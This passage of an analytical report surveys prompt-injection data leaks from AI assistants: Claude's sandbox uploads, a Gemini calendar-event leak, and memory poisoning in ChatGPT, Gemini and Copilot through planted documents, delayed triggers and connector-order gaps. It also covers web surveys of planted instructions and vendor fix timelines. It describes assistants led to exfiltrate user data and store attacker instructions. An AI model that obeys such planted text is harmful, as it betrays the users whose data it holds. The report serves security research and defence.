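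The sandbox exit exposed fewer companies than individuals. Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude convinced to exfiltrate private data* states that network access was on by default for individual Pro and Max subscribers and off for Team and Enterprise plans. If an administrator turned it on for a Team plan, it became active for everyone on it.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, saying it concerned model safety and was out of scope. Rehberger argued that it was a security issue because it involved an adversary rather than an accident. Five days after his report, Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed a process error. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that an outsider could trick Claude into sending data out. It advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected, but few people who ask for a summary will do that.

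Rehberger proposed that the sandbox should let Claude connect only to the logged-in user's account. Programs that need the connection could still use it, and the protection would not depend on Claude recognising an attack. In January 2026, Willison noted that PromptArmor had used the same connection to take files through Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. After Luz's report, Anthropic fixed the flaw involving hidden text in the link. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), last updated on 27 May 2026, seven months after Rehberger's report, still lists the other issues as being addressed.

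### A calendar event as an exit

In January 2026, The Hacker News reported a flaw, found by Miggo Security, that let an attacker get data out of Google's Gemini through Google Calendar, without an outside website. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with planted instructions in its description. When the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini summarised all their meetings for a particular day, wrote the summary into the description of a new event, and then gave the victim a harmless answer. Miggo said that in many companies' calendar set-ups, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

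Checking links could not have prevented this leak, because the data stayed within Google's service, moving from private events to one the attacker could see. Gemini had permission to read the victim's meetings and create events, and the calendar then shared the new event according to its settings. Slack AI had a similar problem in 2024, when the author of a public message could influence what it did with a private note.

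Miggo described the leak as needing no direct action by the user, but the victim did have to ask Gemini about their schedule. The leak also depended on the company's sharing settings, and Miggo did not say how many companies had settings that would expose the event. Google has since fixed the flaw. Asking the user to approve each new event would probably work better than Anthropic's "Show Image" button did, because someone who had only asked about Tuesday's meetings would have good reason to wonder why Gemini was trying to create one.

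The security company Praetorian, quoted in the same article, warned that data could leak through any field, log, database entry or file that an assistant can write to. The generated documents in ReLeak worked in much the same way.

### What the customer can see

An image leak sends its request from the victim's own computer, so a company that monitors its employees' web traffic has some chance of noticing. In ShadowLeak, the request went straight from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's, and the company's network carried only an employee's normal conversation with ChatGPT. Radware points out that web filters, monitoring software on the employee's computer and browser policies therefore could not detect the leak.

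The vendor can detect this kind of leak more easily than an image leak because its own software makes the request. OpenAI could look for a Deep Research session that visited an unknown site with a long encoded string in the address, or a chat that opened dozens of links on one site in a row. Customers have to rely on the vendor to check for leaks and report what it finds.

Radware suggests that companies remove hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but admits that this does much less against a manipulated agent. An attacker doesn't need to hide instructions that read like normal business text. Radware prefers continuous monitoring that compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for, and was offering such a product in private beta at the time. A customer can monitor an agent in somebody else's cloud only if the vendor provides a record of the agent's actions.

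The table lists what each victim had to do and what they might have noticed.

| Case | What the victim did | How the data left | What the victim might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Connected Gmail and asked Deep Research about the day's emails | Page opened from OpenAI's servers | The attacker's email in the inbox |
| ZombieAgent | Asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail | Ready-made links opened from OpenAI's servers | An email containing many similar links |
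| ChatGPT sandbox | Pasted in a prompt or used a custom GPT | Name lookups | The odd prompt, if they had pasted one |
| Claude, Rehberger's version | Asked for a summary of a document | Upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | Unexpected steps while Claude worked |
| Claude, Luz's version | Followed a link and pressed Enter | Upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | The hidden text, after sending it |
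| Claude's page fetching | Led Claude to the attacker's site | Choice among links | Claude opening many pages on one site |
| Gemini | Asked about their schedule | New calendar event | The event in their own calendar |
| Rovo | Uploaded a file and asked for help with tickets | Page opened by Rovo | No trace on reopening the chat |

The Gemini victim had the best chance of finding evidence, because the stolen summary was in their own calendar. Even Anthropic could easily miss the leak from Claude's sandbox, because its network records would show the sandbox contacting Anthropic's own service, which programs there may do for legitimate reasons. To spot the leak, Anthropic would have to notice that the account receiving the file belonged to someone other than the user in the chat.

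The claim that nobody is known to have exploited ChatGPT's sandbox flaw also depends on records that probably only OpenAI and the operators of its lookup servers hold. Check Point Research's report doesn't mention whether anyone searched those records.

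## Leaks through poisoned memory

Most of the leaks described so far ended with the chat or task in which they began, and the attacker could get more data only when the assistant read the planted text again. If the planted text puts a poisoned note in the assistant's memory, one reading is enough, because the vendor's software adds the note to later chats and the model treats it as something the user once said.

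### Writing, storing and recall

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide such an attack into steps that must all succeed. The assistant has to write the note, the software has to bring it back in a later chat, and the model has to act on it. The chance of a leak in any one later chat is therefore a product:

P(leak) = P(written) × P(recalled, if written) × P(acted on, if recalled)

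A poisoned note in memory can cause a leak in any later chat, whereas an ordinary planted instruction usually has only one chance to work. Suppose that in each chat there is a one-in-ten chance that the software recalls a stored note and the model obeys it. If the chats are independent, the chance of at least one leak in thirty chats is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the steps separately. They built 700 test cases, each pairing an ordinary document with a false memory to plant, and used a language model to search for planted wording that worked across many documents. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted much better, storing it in only 15 of the 200 cases meant to change how an assistant used its tools. Once the software had recalled a poisoned note, the models took the action the attacker wanted in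 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations.

The researchers imitated the way commercial assistants handle documents and memory, so the success rates were not measured on the actual ChatGPT or Claude products. The results suggest that models differ most in what they save to memory, and that a model usually acts on a poisoned note once it is in memory.

Users have the best chance of noticing a poisoned memory when the assistant saves it. According to OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT notifies users when it saves or updates a memory. Johann Rehberger saw similar notices in Google's Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. These notices also appear for memories users want saved, so users may stop reading them.

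After that, the user has to look in the assistant's settings to find the memory. When OpenAI announced the feature in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it said that memories weren't linked to specific conversations and that deleting a chat didn't erase them. A user who found a strange memory would therefore have had trouble tracing it to the page that caused it.

Recall is the hardest step to see. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, ChatGPT's software appended saved memories to the developer's standing instructions. So a stranger's sentence that entered the first chat as fetched text, which has the lowest priority, and was saved as a memory came back in later chats with the highest priority.

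### Planted memories in ChatGPT, May 2024

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 and switched it on by default. The following month, Rehberger told the company that a stranger could use planted text to write to that memory. In *ChatGPT*, a post on Embrace The Red, he describes trying this with an uploaded image, a web page, and a Google document that ChatGPT opened through a connected account.

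ChatGPT easily saved each item on the document's list as a memory and used them in a new chat. An image could also plant memories. Rehberger could create dozens of false memories at once, and planted text could also delete every memory the user had.

Planting a memory through a web page was harder. ChatGPT read the page but at first did not save anything. Rehberger suspected a fixed rule that switched off the memory tool once a web page had entered the chat, which would have been a strong defence. He then got ChatGPT to save memories by combining the save with another task, and also by delaying it until later in the conversation. Each method worked only a few times, but a fixed rule would have stopped both, so he concluded that the resistance probably came from the model or from a second model screening the text. Documents and images seemed to have no such protection.

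These attacks corrupted ChatGPT's record of its user, but no data left. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue.

### SpAIware, September 2024

A memory can hold instructions as well as facts. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a demonstration Rehberger sent OpenAI in June 2024 that combined a planted memory with the old image leak. The leak no longer worked well on the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI checked image addresses. But that check ran in the web page, and OpenAI had released its new macOS app without one.

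In the demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted web page. Text on the page made ChatGPT save a memory with an instruction to add an image to its answers and put the conversation in the image's address. From then on, even in new chats, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to Rehberger's server. The image could be invisible. Rehberger noted that an attacker could technically use the same connection to send the assistant new instructions.

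The planted text stopped working in July, evidently because something had changed at OpenAI, but he found a replacement that worked. The change gave about as much protection as the earlier refusal with the web page.

In September 2024, OpenAI blocked the leak through images in ChatGPT's macOS app. Rehberger made clear that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store whatever its author wanted in memory.

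An app update also doesn't remove a poisoned note from the user's account, so a victim would have had to find and delete it. The note was mostly harmless once the update blocked the leak, but an attacker could use it again if somebody found another way to send the data out.

### Tenable and the browsing model

At the end of December 2024, Tenable reported a new way to plant instructions in ChatGPT and a new way to get data out. By then ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and worked from what SearchGPT wrote back. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or conversation. This is a sensible precaution, because an outsider who takes control of SearchGPT finds no private data there.

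Tenable found SearchGPT very easy to mislead. A comment under a blog post could make it include instructions for ChatGPT in its summary. The summary then became part of ChatGPT's side of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed the instructions, apparently without identifying them as another model's output. The instructions could, for example, make ChatGPT save a memory. So although SearchGPT's isolation stopped it from reading the user's memories, it could still cause ChatGPT to write them.

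The attacker only needed to comment on the blog. Tenable also created websites on obscure subjects, which ChatGPT's search found when a user asked a relevant question. A display bug let the researchers hide the added instructions from the user, but ChatGPT still showed its "Memory updated" notice.

In the full demonstration, the stored memory made ChatGPT leak private information with every answer, through a route past the link check that carried one character at a time. This slow rate seriously limits an attack that runs once, but it matters much less when the instruction returns in every chat.

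Tenable ran the published memory demonstration on the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT. It confirmed that several of its attacks still worked after ChatGPT 5 launched, but its demonstrations on the newer version do not include the memory attack.

Tenable's advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*, rates the flaw as medium severity and describes it as unpatched. Its timeline ends in March 2025, after six requests for an update with no recorded answer. In November 2025, Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of its findings, so the advisory may be out of date.

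The isolation would have protected memory better if ChatGPT's software had treated SearchGPT's summary as untrusted text and blocked all saves to memory while the summary was in the conversation.

### ZombieAgent's memory stage

By the time Radware developed ZombieAgent, in September 2025, OpenAI had introduced limits of roughly this kind. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory in the same chat, so instructions in a stranger's email could not directly make it save a note. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's link that came from memory, so a note could not supply the link for sending data out.

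Radware got past both. The connector limit applied in only one order, so ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. The limit also didn't cover files that the user shared, so a shared file could make ChatGPT create, change and delete memories.

Radware used such a file to plant two notes. One made ChatGPT read an email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The other made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The links for sending data out were in the email, so ChatGPT never had to open a link from memory.

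An attacker could also presumably change the instructions by sending a new email, without altering the victim's memory again. The note about sensitive information also caused ChatGPT to gather in memory details the user had mentioned in chats weeks apart. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user explicitly asks, but a planted note that looks like the user's own standing request could plausibly count as asking.

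Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. A wrong date or dose in a user's own history would be much harder to notice than a leak, which the user might spot in a list of opened links.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025. Radware's timeline doesn't include what changed in memory. ChatGPT later began refusing to open unfamiliar links from emails, which would have blocked this route for leaking data even if a shared file could still add a note to memory.

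### Delayed triggers in Gemini

OpenAI's connector limit failed partly because of the order of events, and Google's defence for Gemini had a similar weakness. Gemini generally would not use sensitive tools, including memory, while processing outside text. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes the result of Rehberger's test of this defence on a paid Gemini subscription in late 2024.

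His document told Gemini to save information only after the user gave an ordinary reply that they were likely to give. When the user did, Gemini saved several false facts about them, apparently because it took the reply as the user's own request. Rehberger had first noticed the weakness in late 2023 while testing Google Bard, Gemini's predecessor, as he explains in *Google Gemini*, an earlier post on Embrace The Red.

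The planted text was still in the context when the user replied, so it was still dangerous. A limit of this kind has to last as long as the outsider's text stays in the context. Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before using any sensitive tool from that point on.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, but left open the possibility of a fix. When Gemini saved a memory, it showed a clear notice with a link to the saved information. The Dutch technology site Techzine reports that Google had earlier restricted links in Gemini's answers and, with no known way left to send data out, did nothing further about delayed triggers.

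Rehberger's demonstration planted false facts and leaked no data, so Google's rating was reasonable for what he had shown. But the rating depended on attackers having no other way to get data out, and Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes one, in which Gemini's own browsing could send the user's saved information and location to an outsider. Tenable rated that flaw high, though nobody has shown the two attacks working together.

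Other researchers have planted lasting memories in Gemini. An academic study quoted in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's assistants, and one of its five attack classes was permanent memory poisoning.

### Two Copilots

Microsoft added memory to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and switched it on by default. In *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger describes repeating his ChatGPT attack on Copilot. The user uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein, asked for a summary and answered a harmless follow-up question, which triggered Copilot to save the planted instructions to memory. Whenever the user later typed a password or code, Copilot displayed a preview of a small web page that leaked what the user had typed.

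The preview feature removed external images but still loaded external fonts, so the secret leaked through the address of a font. The Content Security Policy should have blocked this, but it varied between the websites and apps that contained Copilot and was looser for fonts than for images.

Microsoft addressed both the writing of memories and the font leak that let data out. It reported the memory flaw fixed on 6 December 2025 and the font leak fixed on 5 March 2026. Rehberger thinks Microsoft fixed the memory flaw through further training and filtering of incoming text. If he is right, the fix relies on recognising planted instructions, and a reworded one might still get through.

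Investigators would have had little evidence. Copilot showed "Memory updated" in small type below the user's message, but according to Microsoft's April 2026 documentation, changes to memory created no entries in the company's audit log.

Rehberger also planted memories in the consumer Copilot through an uploaded file, and Microsoft reported a fix on the same December day. That month Varonis reported CoSnitch, a set of three flaws in Copilot Personal, one of which let a web page write a memory. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the user only had to ask Copilot to summarise the page, and Copilot returned a normal summary and saved the hidden instruction. Unless Varonis ran its test before Microsoft's fix, the fix covered files but missed web pages.

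The other two flaws formed a one-click leak much like Reprompt. The researchers learnt about the safeguards by asking Copilot to explain its refusals.

Varonis found that memories in Copilot had no expiry date. Changing the password, ending signed-in sessions and re-enrolling the user's device are standard steps after a break-in, but they did not delete the memories. These steps remove an intruder's access to an account, whereas the attacker's instruction was stored in the account's own data and was visible only in the memory settings.

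Varonis demonstrated that a page could write a memory to Copilot, and gave an example in which Copilot treated a known software flaw as no risk. It lists forwarding the user's future conversations as another possible use of such a memory. However, the email theft it demonstrated used the link, not the memory.

CoSnitch has a severity score of 8.8, according to TechRadar. Microsoft introduced its first protections in February 2026 and completed the fix on 18 August, according to the Russian security magazine Xakep. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. However, Microsoft has found companies using planted memories for commercial gain, as the next section describes.

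### Possible remedies

Four remedies come up repeatedly: asking the user before the assistant saves a memory, showing where a memory came from, blocking new memories while the context contains an outsider's text, and making memories expire. The table shows how far each vendor had gone in adopting them, based on what researchers and the vendors have described.

| Remedy | ChatGPT | Gemini | Microsoft Copilot |
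|---|---|---|---|
| Asking first | No; notice after saving | No; notice after saving | No; notice after saving in the business version |
| Showing the source | Partly; sources under some answers | Not described | No audit log entries in the business version, April 2026 |
| Barring writes | Partly; after a connector was used | Partly; until the user's next reply | Not described; probably filtering instead |
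| Expiry | Automatic revision, no fixed expiry | Not described | None in the consumer version |

Rehberger has urged all three companies to have their assistants ask before saving a memory, though he accepts automatic saving when the user's own message clearly calls for it. Asking should work better than Anthropic's "Show Image" button did, because users can usually tell whether a short note about themselves is true, but couldn't tell from the button whether an image's address contained stolen data.

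If users must approve a note before it is saved to memory, the software has to ask for that approval and display the exact note. If the model asks in the chat, planted text can influence the wording, and a delayed trigger already works by getting the user to say something that sounds like agreement. An attacker can also phrase a harmful note as a routine preference about file storage or formatting, which a busy person might approve.

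OpenAI has moved towards saving memories with less involvement from the user. *Dreaming*, which OpenAI published in 2026, describes software that compiles memories in the background from past chats, without relying on requests to remember something. ChatGPT may then have no chance during the conversation to ask the user before saving a memory.

OpenAI has gone furthest in showing users the sources behind an answer. Its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that a list below an answer may name the past chat, saved memory, file or connected email that contributed to it. This gives users a chance to notice a poisoned note when ChatGPT uses it, which earlier versions barely offered. OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped an answer, and that the summary of a user's memories may leave out details.

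Recording the name of the page or file that was open when the assistant wrote each memory would help more. A user could then see that a supposed preference had come from a stranger's document. The software could also use the record, for instance by never letting a memory from such a document start a search of the user's mailbox.

Barring memory writes once outside text has entered a chat is the strongest of the four defences because it doesn't depend on the user or on recognising an attack. The attempts so far failed because OpenAI's connector limit left out shared files and Gemini's limit lasted only until the user's next message. An effective bar would cover every way that outside text can arrive, including summaries written by a browsing model, and would last for the rest of the chat. The inconvenience would be small, since someone who wants the assistant to remember a fact from a document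 could type it into a new chat.

Background compilation makes the bar harder to apply, because the software may later read a chat that contains a stranger's document. OpenAI also says memory can draw on content from connected apps, such as Gmail, so an outsider's email might influence memory even if nothing is saved during a conversation. This is an inference from OpenAI's description, and *Dreaming* presents no such attack. In *Dreaming*, OpenAI evaluates memory on carrying context forward, following preferences and staying current, and none of these aims concerns who supplied the information.

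To keep a stranger's document from planting a memory, users can open it in a temporary chat, which OpenAI says never creates or updates memories. A temporary chat can still use existing memories unless the user turns that off at the start, so a planted note that is already saved may still take effect.

Controlled tests suggest that checking text as it is saved to memory isn't enough when the defence has to judge the text itself. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing defences at this stage were much weaker against anything more complicated than a directly planted falsehood, such as an instruction that stays dormant until a particular context appears. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, two agents that can carry out tasks on a user's computer. Planting succeeded at average rates of 73.7 and 66.9 per cent. A defence written into the agent's instructions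 cut planting substantially, but did little once a poisoned note was in memory.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and recalling more freely makes agents better at long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

Expiry is the only one of the four that limits the damage from a note nobody has noticed. If memories lapsed after thirty days, the leak would stop by then unless the user opened the attacker's document again. Expiry would also annoy users, who would have to keep repeating facts about themselves, such as that they are vegetarian. Vendors could reduce the annoyance by letting only automatically saved memories lapse.

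OpenAI's automatic revision removes stale facts from memory, for example by changing a planned trip into a past one once the date goes by. A planted instruction about how to answer has no date attached, so it may never look stale.

Unless a defense expires or blocks a poisoned note, the user has to delete it, and background compilation has made that more work. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a piece of information to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, and to remove it from the memory summary, stored files and connected apps. A victim therefore has to find the attacker's document as well as the note. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, so the evidence may be gone if a victim deletes the note and waits to report the attack.

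## Evidence of use by real attackers

Researchers using their own accounts produced every leak described so far. People with no research purpose have also planted instructions for AI systems, on thousands of web pages and in links that companies send by email. Very few of these instructions were meant to steal data, and none of the surveys that collected them identifies anyone whose data was stolen.

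### Who says there were no victims

For each of the main Copilot flaws, someone has stated that they knew of no victims. The strength of each statement as evidence depends on which records its source could search.

| Flaw | Who made the statement | Records that could show a theft |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft, and Aim for the customers it knew of | Microsoft's, of requests its Teams service passed on |
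| SearchLeak | Microsoft | Microsoft's, of links opened and pictures Bing fetched; the employer's, of its staff's web traffic |
| CoSnitch | Varonis | Microsoft's, of links opened in Copilot Personal |
| ReLeak | Cato, for the customers it knew of | Microsoft's, of what Bing, its document software and Copilot's sandbox sent out |

Microsoft held nearly all of these records. Varonis and Cato had no access to them, so their statements show little more than that they knew of no victims. The CoSnitch statement is probably the weakest. Varonis sells to companies, but the flaw affected private accounts, which few companies monitor. The flaw also stayed at least partly open for eight months after Varonis reported it.

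Reports can also claim more than their source did. The Next Web writes that Microsoft fixed SearchLeak before anyone exploited it, and then that Microsoft says there is no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft made only the second claim, which would be true even if it had never looked for evidence.

Varonis advised employers to watch for signs of SearchLeak, such as unusual requests to Bing's image search and suspicious links to Copilot's search page. A company that kept records of its web traffic could also have searched them for past signs. This would not have worked for ReLeak's sandbox route, because that data never crossed the company's network.

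Microsoft's statements would be much more convincing if it reported that it had searched its records from early 2025 and found only the requests that Aim's researchers sent while testing EchoLeak. Those requests should be in the records, so finding them would show outsiders that the search could detect a theft.

### What people plant on web pages

Among surveys of the public web, the largest count of planted instructions comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. The study searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It looked for 3,963 phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, then reviewed the matches and removed tutorials and news articles that only quoted such commands. It confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Results from two services that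 scan machines connected to the internet brought the total to 15,387.

The researchers sorted the instructions by purpose, and some count under more than one.

| Purpose | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Keeping personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding the AI system's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
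| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtaining data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 instructions in the last row were requests for the developer's standing instructions, which are not the user's data. The other four, roughly one in 3,800 of all the instructions found, were requests for secrets.

Most of the rest look like disputes between website owners and the AI companies that collect their pages. Site operators wrote roughly four-fifths of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Only 220 were in comments and other text from visitors, which is where Tenable's researchers planted instructions for ChatGPT.

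The researchers also tested whether such text works by having 13 models summarize pages containing 100 of the planted instructions, in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. That rate is low, but nobody had refined these instructions against a particular product, whereas Radware's researchers reworded their ShadowLeak email until it worked every time. The test models also had no mailbox to leak from.

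Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive, each holding two to three billion pages. Gemini classified the pages that matched known phrases, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, attempts at search-engine marketing, requests for AI systems to stay away, and some helpful instructions to add context to summaries. It also found a "small number" of instructions aimed at theft. The one example it shows came from a website author who was evidently running an experiment.

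Google did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as ones that reused the prompts researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale. It reported that detections in its malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The category also includes instructions to delete files, so the increase may have little to do with stolen data.

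### Fraudsters and puzzle-setters

Security companies that monitor the web for their customers use stronger language. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes planted instructions as "actively weaponized". The most common aim in its data was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), followed by destroying data (14.2 per cent) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5 per cent).

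One of Unit 42's twelve examples concerns leaked information. The footer of a personal website contains a visible request for a company's contact details, next to the copyright notice. Unit 42 rates this example critical because it grades each instruction by the harm it would cause if an AI system obeyed. That is a reasonable way to decide what to block, but the rating doesn't indicate that a leak was likely.

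A scam advertisement for "military glasses" is better evidence of criminal intent. The page contained 24 attempts, hidden in different ways, to make an AI ad reviewer approve the advertisement. Whoever wrote it put in real effort and stood to make money. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an ad checker in use. On the four levels of evidence, the advertisement is an attempt seen in the wild, and it targeted a company's review system, not anyone's private data.

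Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten live websites that the security company Forcepoint had flagged. One has a hidden comment that asks AI assistants for an API key, which Sewani classes as attempted theft. The comment also tells the assistant not to reveal "the flag". In hacking competitions, a flag is the hidden text that contestants have to find, so the page may well have been a puzzle whose author wanted to hinder contestants who used AI, a possibility Sewani doesn't discuss.

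Another of the ten sites, which tries to make an assistant send 5,000 dollars to the site's owner, is also among Unit 42's examples. Because the lists overlap, adding them together would count some sites twice.

### Companies that plant memories

Marketing provides the clearest case of outsiders using a technique that researchers had demonstrated. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a prompt taken from the link, as in Reprompt. The prompt asked for a summary of the page and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some companies sent such links by email.

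Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Free tools generate buttons with such links, and their makers advertise them as a way to improve a site's standing with AI assistants. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising copy in the assistant's memory.

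Microsoft counted prompts, so the figure doesn't show how many memories any assistant saved. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported behaviours. The prompts were real-world attempts to poison memory, but they didn't try to steal data, and no data left anyone's account.

The marketing cases show that ordinary businesses will plant memories in AI assistants when a free tool makes it easy and there is money in it. A thief could use the same kind of link, but would also need a way to get the data out, which a marketer doesn't. A marketing prompt has to name the company to benefit it, so Microsoft could trace each one to its source. A thief would leave out anything traceable and probably avoid obvious words such as "remember". Marketing is therefore likely to be overrepresented among the attempts that surveys detect.

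Microsoft also published searches that companies can run on their own email, Teams messages and clicked links to find such prompts. The searches reach back at most 30 days, so a company that learned of a flaw like CoSnitch on the day it was fixed could have used such a search to check only the last of the eight months in which the flaw was at least partly open.

### What the surveys could miss

The web surveys begin by searching for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, which the attacks that worked on live products mostly avoided. The emails behind EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ReLeak read like ordinary business messages, so such a search would not have found them. The surveys probably catch clumsy attempts fairly reliably but miss many skilled ones, so the 13 attempts to obtain data are a minimum.

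These searches also covered only some of the places where an assistant reads. Common Crawl doesn't include pages behind a login, or the mailboxes, shared documents and company chat where EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Slack leak began. A website can also show its instructions only to AI visitors, as Ayush Paul's did when Claude fetched its pages, so an ordinary crawler would see nothing unusual. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* acknowledges most of these limits.

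Microsoft examined email, but it searched for links containing prompts, not for instructions in the body of a message. Its injection classifier already screens text for Copilot, so Microsoft could presumably count the outside emails the classifier flags each month and have people check a sample. This would give better evidence of attempted theft than another survey of public web pages, though it would still leave out emails like Aim's that the classifier misses.

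### How catalogues label the cases

Public catalogues, a likely starting point for counting incidents, vary in how clearly they separate demonstrations from thefts. PromptRiskDB sorts attacks by the techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It accurately labels PromptArmor's Slack AI case an "exercise", since PromptArmor's researchers staged the theft themselves.

The OECD's AI incident monitor rightly classed the Slack flaw as a plausible harm, but its AI-written summaries can mislead. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) states that the Copilot flaw "allowed attackers" to steal emails and authentication codes, which a reader skimming it could easily take to mean that attackers had done so. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*,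 Varonis presented a proof of concept but no observed cases of exploitation.

Two other entries seem to contain plain errors. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) says that CoSnitch affected both Copilot Personal and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hexnode, which sells security software, points out that the published research identifies only the personal version. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) says that over 50 companies were planting memories, apparently mistaking the number of prompts for the number of companies. Statistics built from these summaries would overstate the number of vulnerable products and the number of companies involved.

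Official vulnerability records avoid such mistakes but contain little information about victims. Their severity ratings can also differ. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 out of 10, while the US government's database gave it 7.5. Infosecurity Magazine found that two of ReLeak's three CVE numbers still had no public record when Cato announced the flaws. CISA listed exploitation of EchoLeak as "none" only three days after the flaw became public, when a customer who had lost data would hardly have had time to find out.

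### How much silence is worth

The lack of reports from victims is weak evidence that attackers are not using these methods. The leak itself is hard to see, because the stolen password or contract would still be in its place. If somebody misused it months later, investigators would have little reason to suspect a chat with an assistant and would more likely blame phishing or a careless colleague.

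Still, the absence of known victims is stronger evidence against many thefts than against a few. If each theft independently has a probability p of coming to light, the chance that n thefts all stay hidden is (1 − p)ⁿ. If only one theft in a hundred comes to light, ten thefts would all stay hidden about 90 per cent of the time, but 500 would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. So even with poor detection, the absence of known victims counts against large-scale theft, but it is almost no evidence against a small theft, such as a spy taking the files of three executives.

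Five hundred thefts could go unnoticed more easily than the formula implies, because it assumes that each theft is detected independently. Thefts through the same flaw tend to leave the same kind of record in the same vendor's logs, so one good search would expose all of them, but without one they may all stay hidden.

There are also reasons to think that real thefts have been uncommon. Google notes that attackers weigh effort against benefits, that planted instructions used to seem exotic and difficult, and that a misled AI system often could not carry out the attacker's orders reliably. A criminal who can get a password with an ordinary phishing email has little reason to spend three months on an attack against Copilot. That argument is getting weaker, because Google expects criminals to automate their work, as Cato did for ReLeak, and attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated.

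A statement that nobody has exploited a flaw also covers only the time before the statement was made. Microsoft fixed its Copilot flaws before the details were published, so later attackers could not simply copy the published methods. PromptArmor and Adversa AI published their findings on Rovo and Grok while, by their accounts, the flaws could still be exploited. Real attacks on those products became most likely after publication, and only Atlassian and xAI are in a position to look for them.

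## How vendors responded

When a researcher reports a leak, the vendor decides whether to treat it as a security flaw, how severe to rate it, what to change and what to tell the public. Some of those decisions appear in advisories and CVE records, and researchers usually publish a dated timeline with their findings.

### How long the fixes took

The table covers leaks whose reporting and fix dates are both public, at least to the month. Where a source gives only a month, the number of days is a range. A dash means the public accounts give no severity score.

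| Product and leak | Reported | Fixed | Days | Severity | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, images | 8 April 2023 | By 15 June 2023 | 68 | – | Exit closed |
| ChatGPT website, images | 9 April 2023 | December 2023, in part | 247–266 | High, in Rehberger's view | Exit narrowed |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, images | 25 February 2024 | 12 June 2024 | 108 | – | Exit closed or narrowed |
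| ChatGPT for macOS, images | June 2024 | September 2024 | 63–121 | – | Exit closed |
| Slack AI, links | 14 August 2024 | 20 August 2024 | 6 | – | Not published |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90–150 | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NIST) | Exits closed, probably |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 50 | – | Exit narrowed |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 | – | Not published |
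| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 | – | Exit narrowed |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 | 8.8 | Not published |
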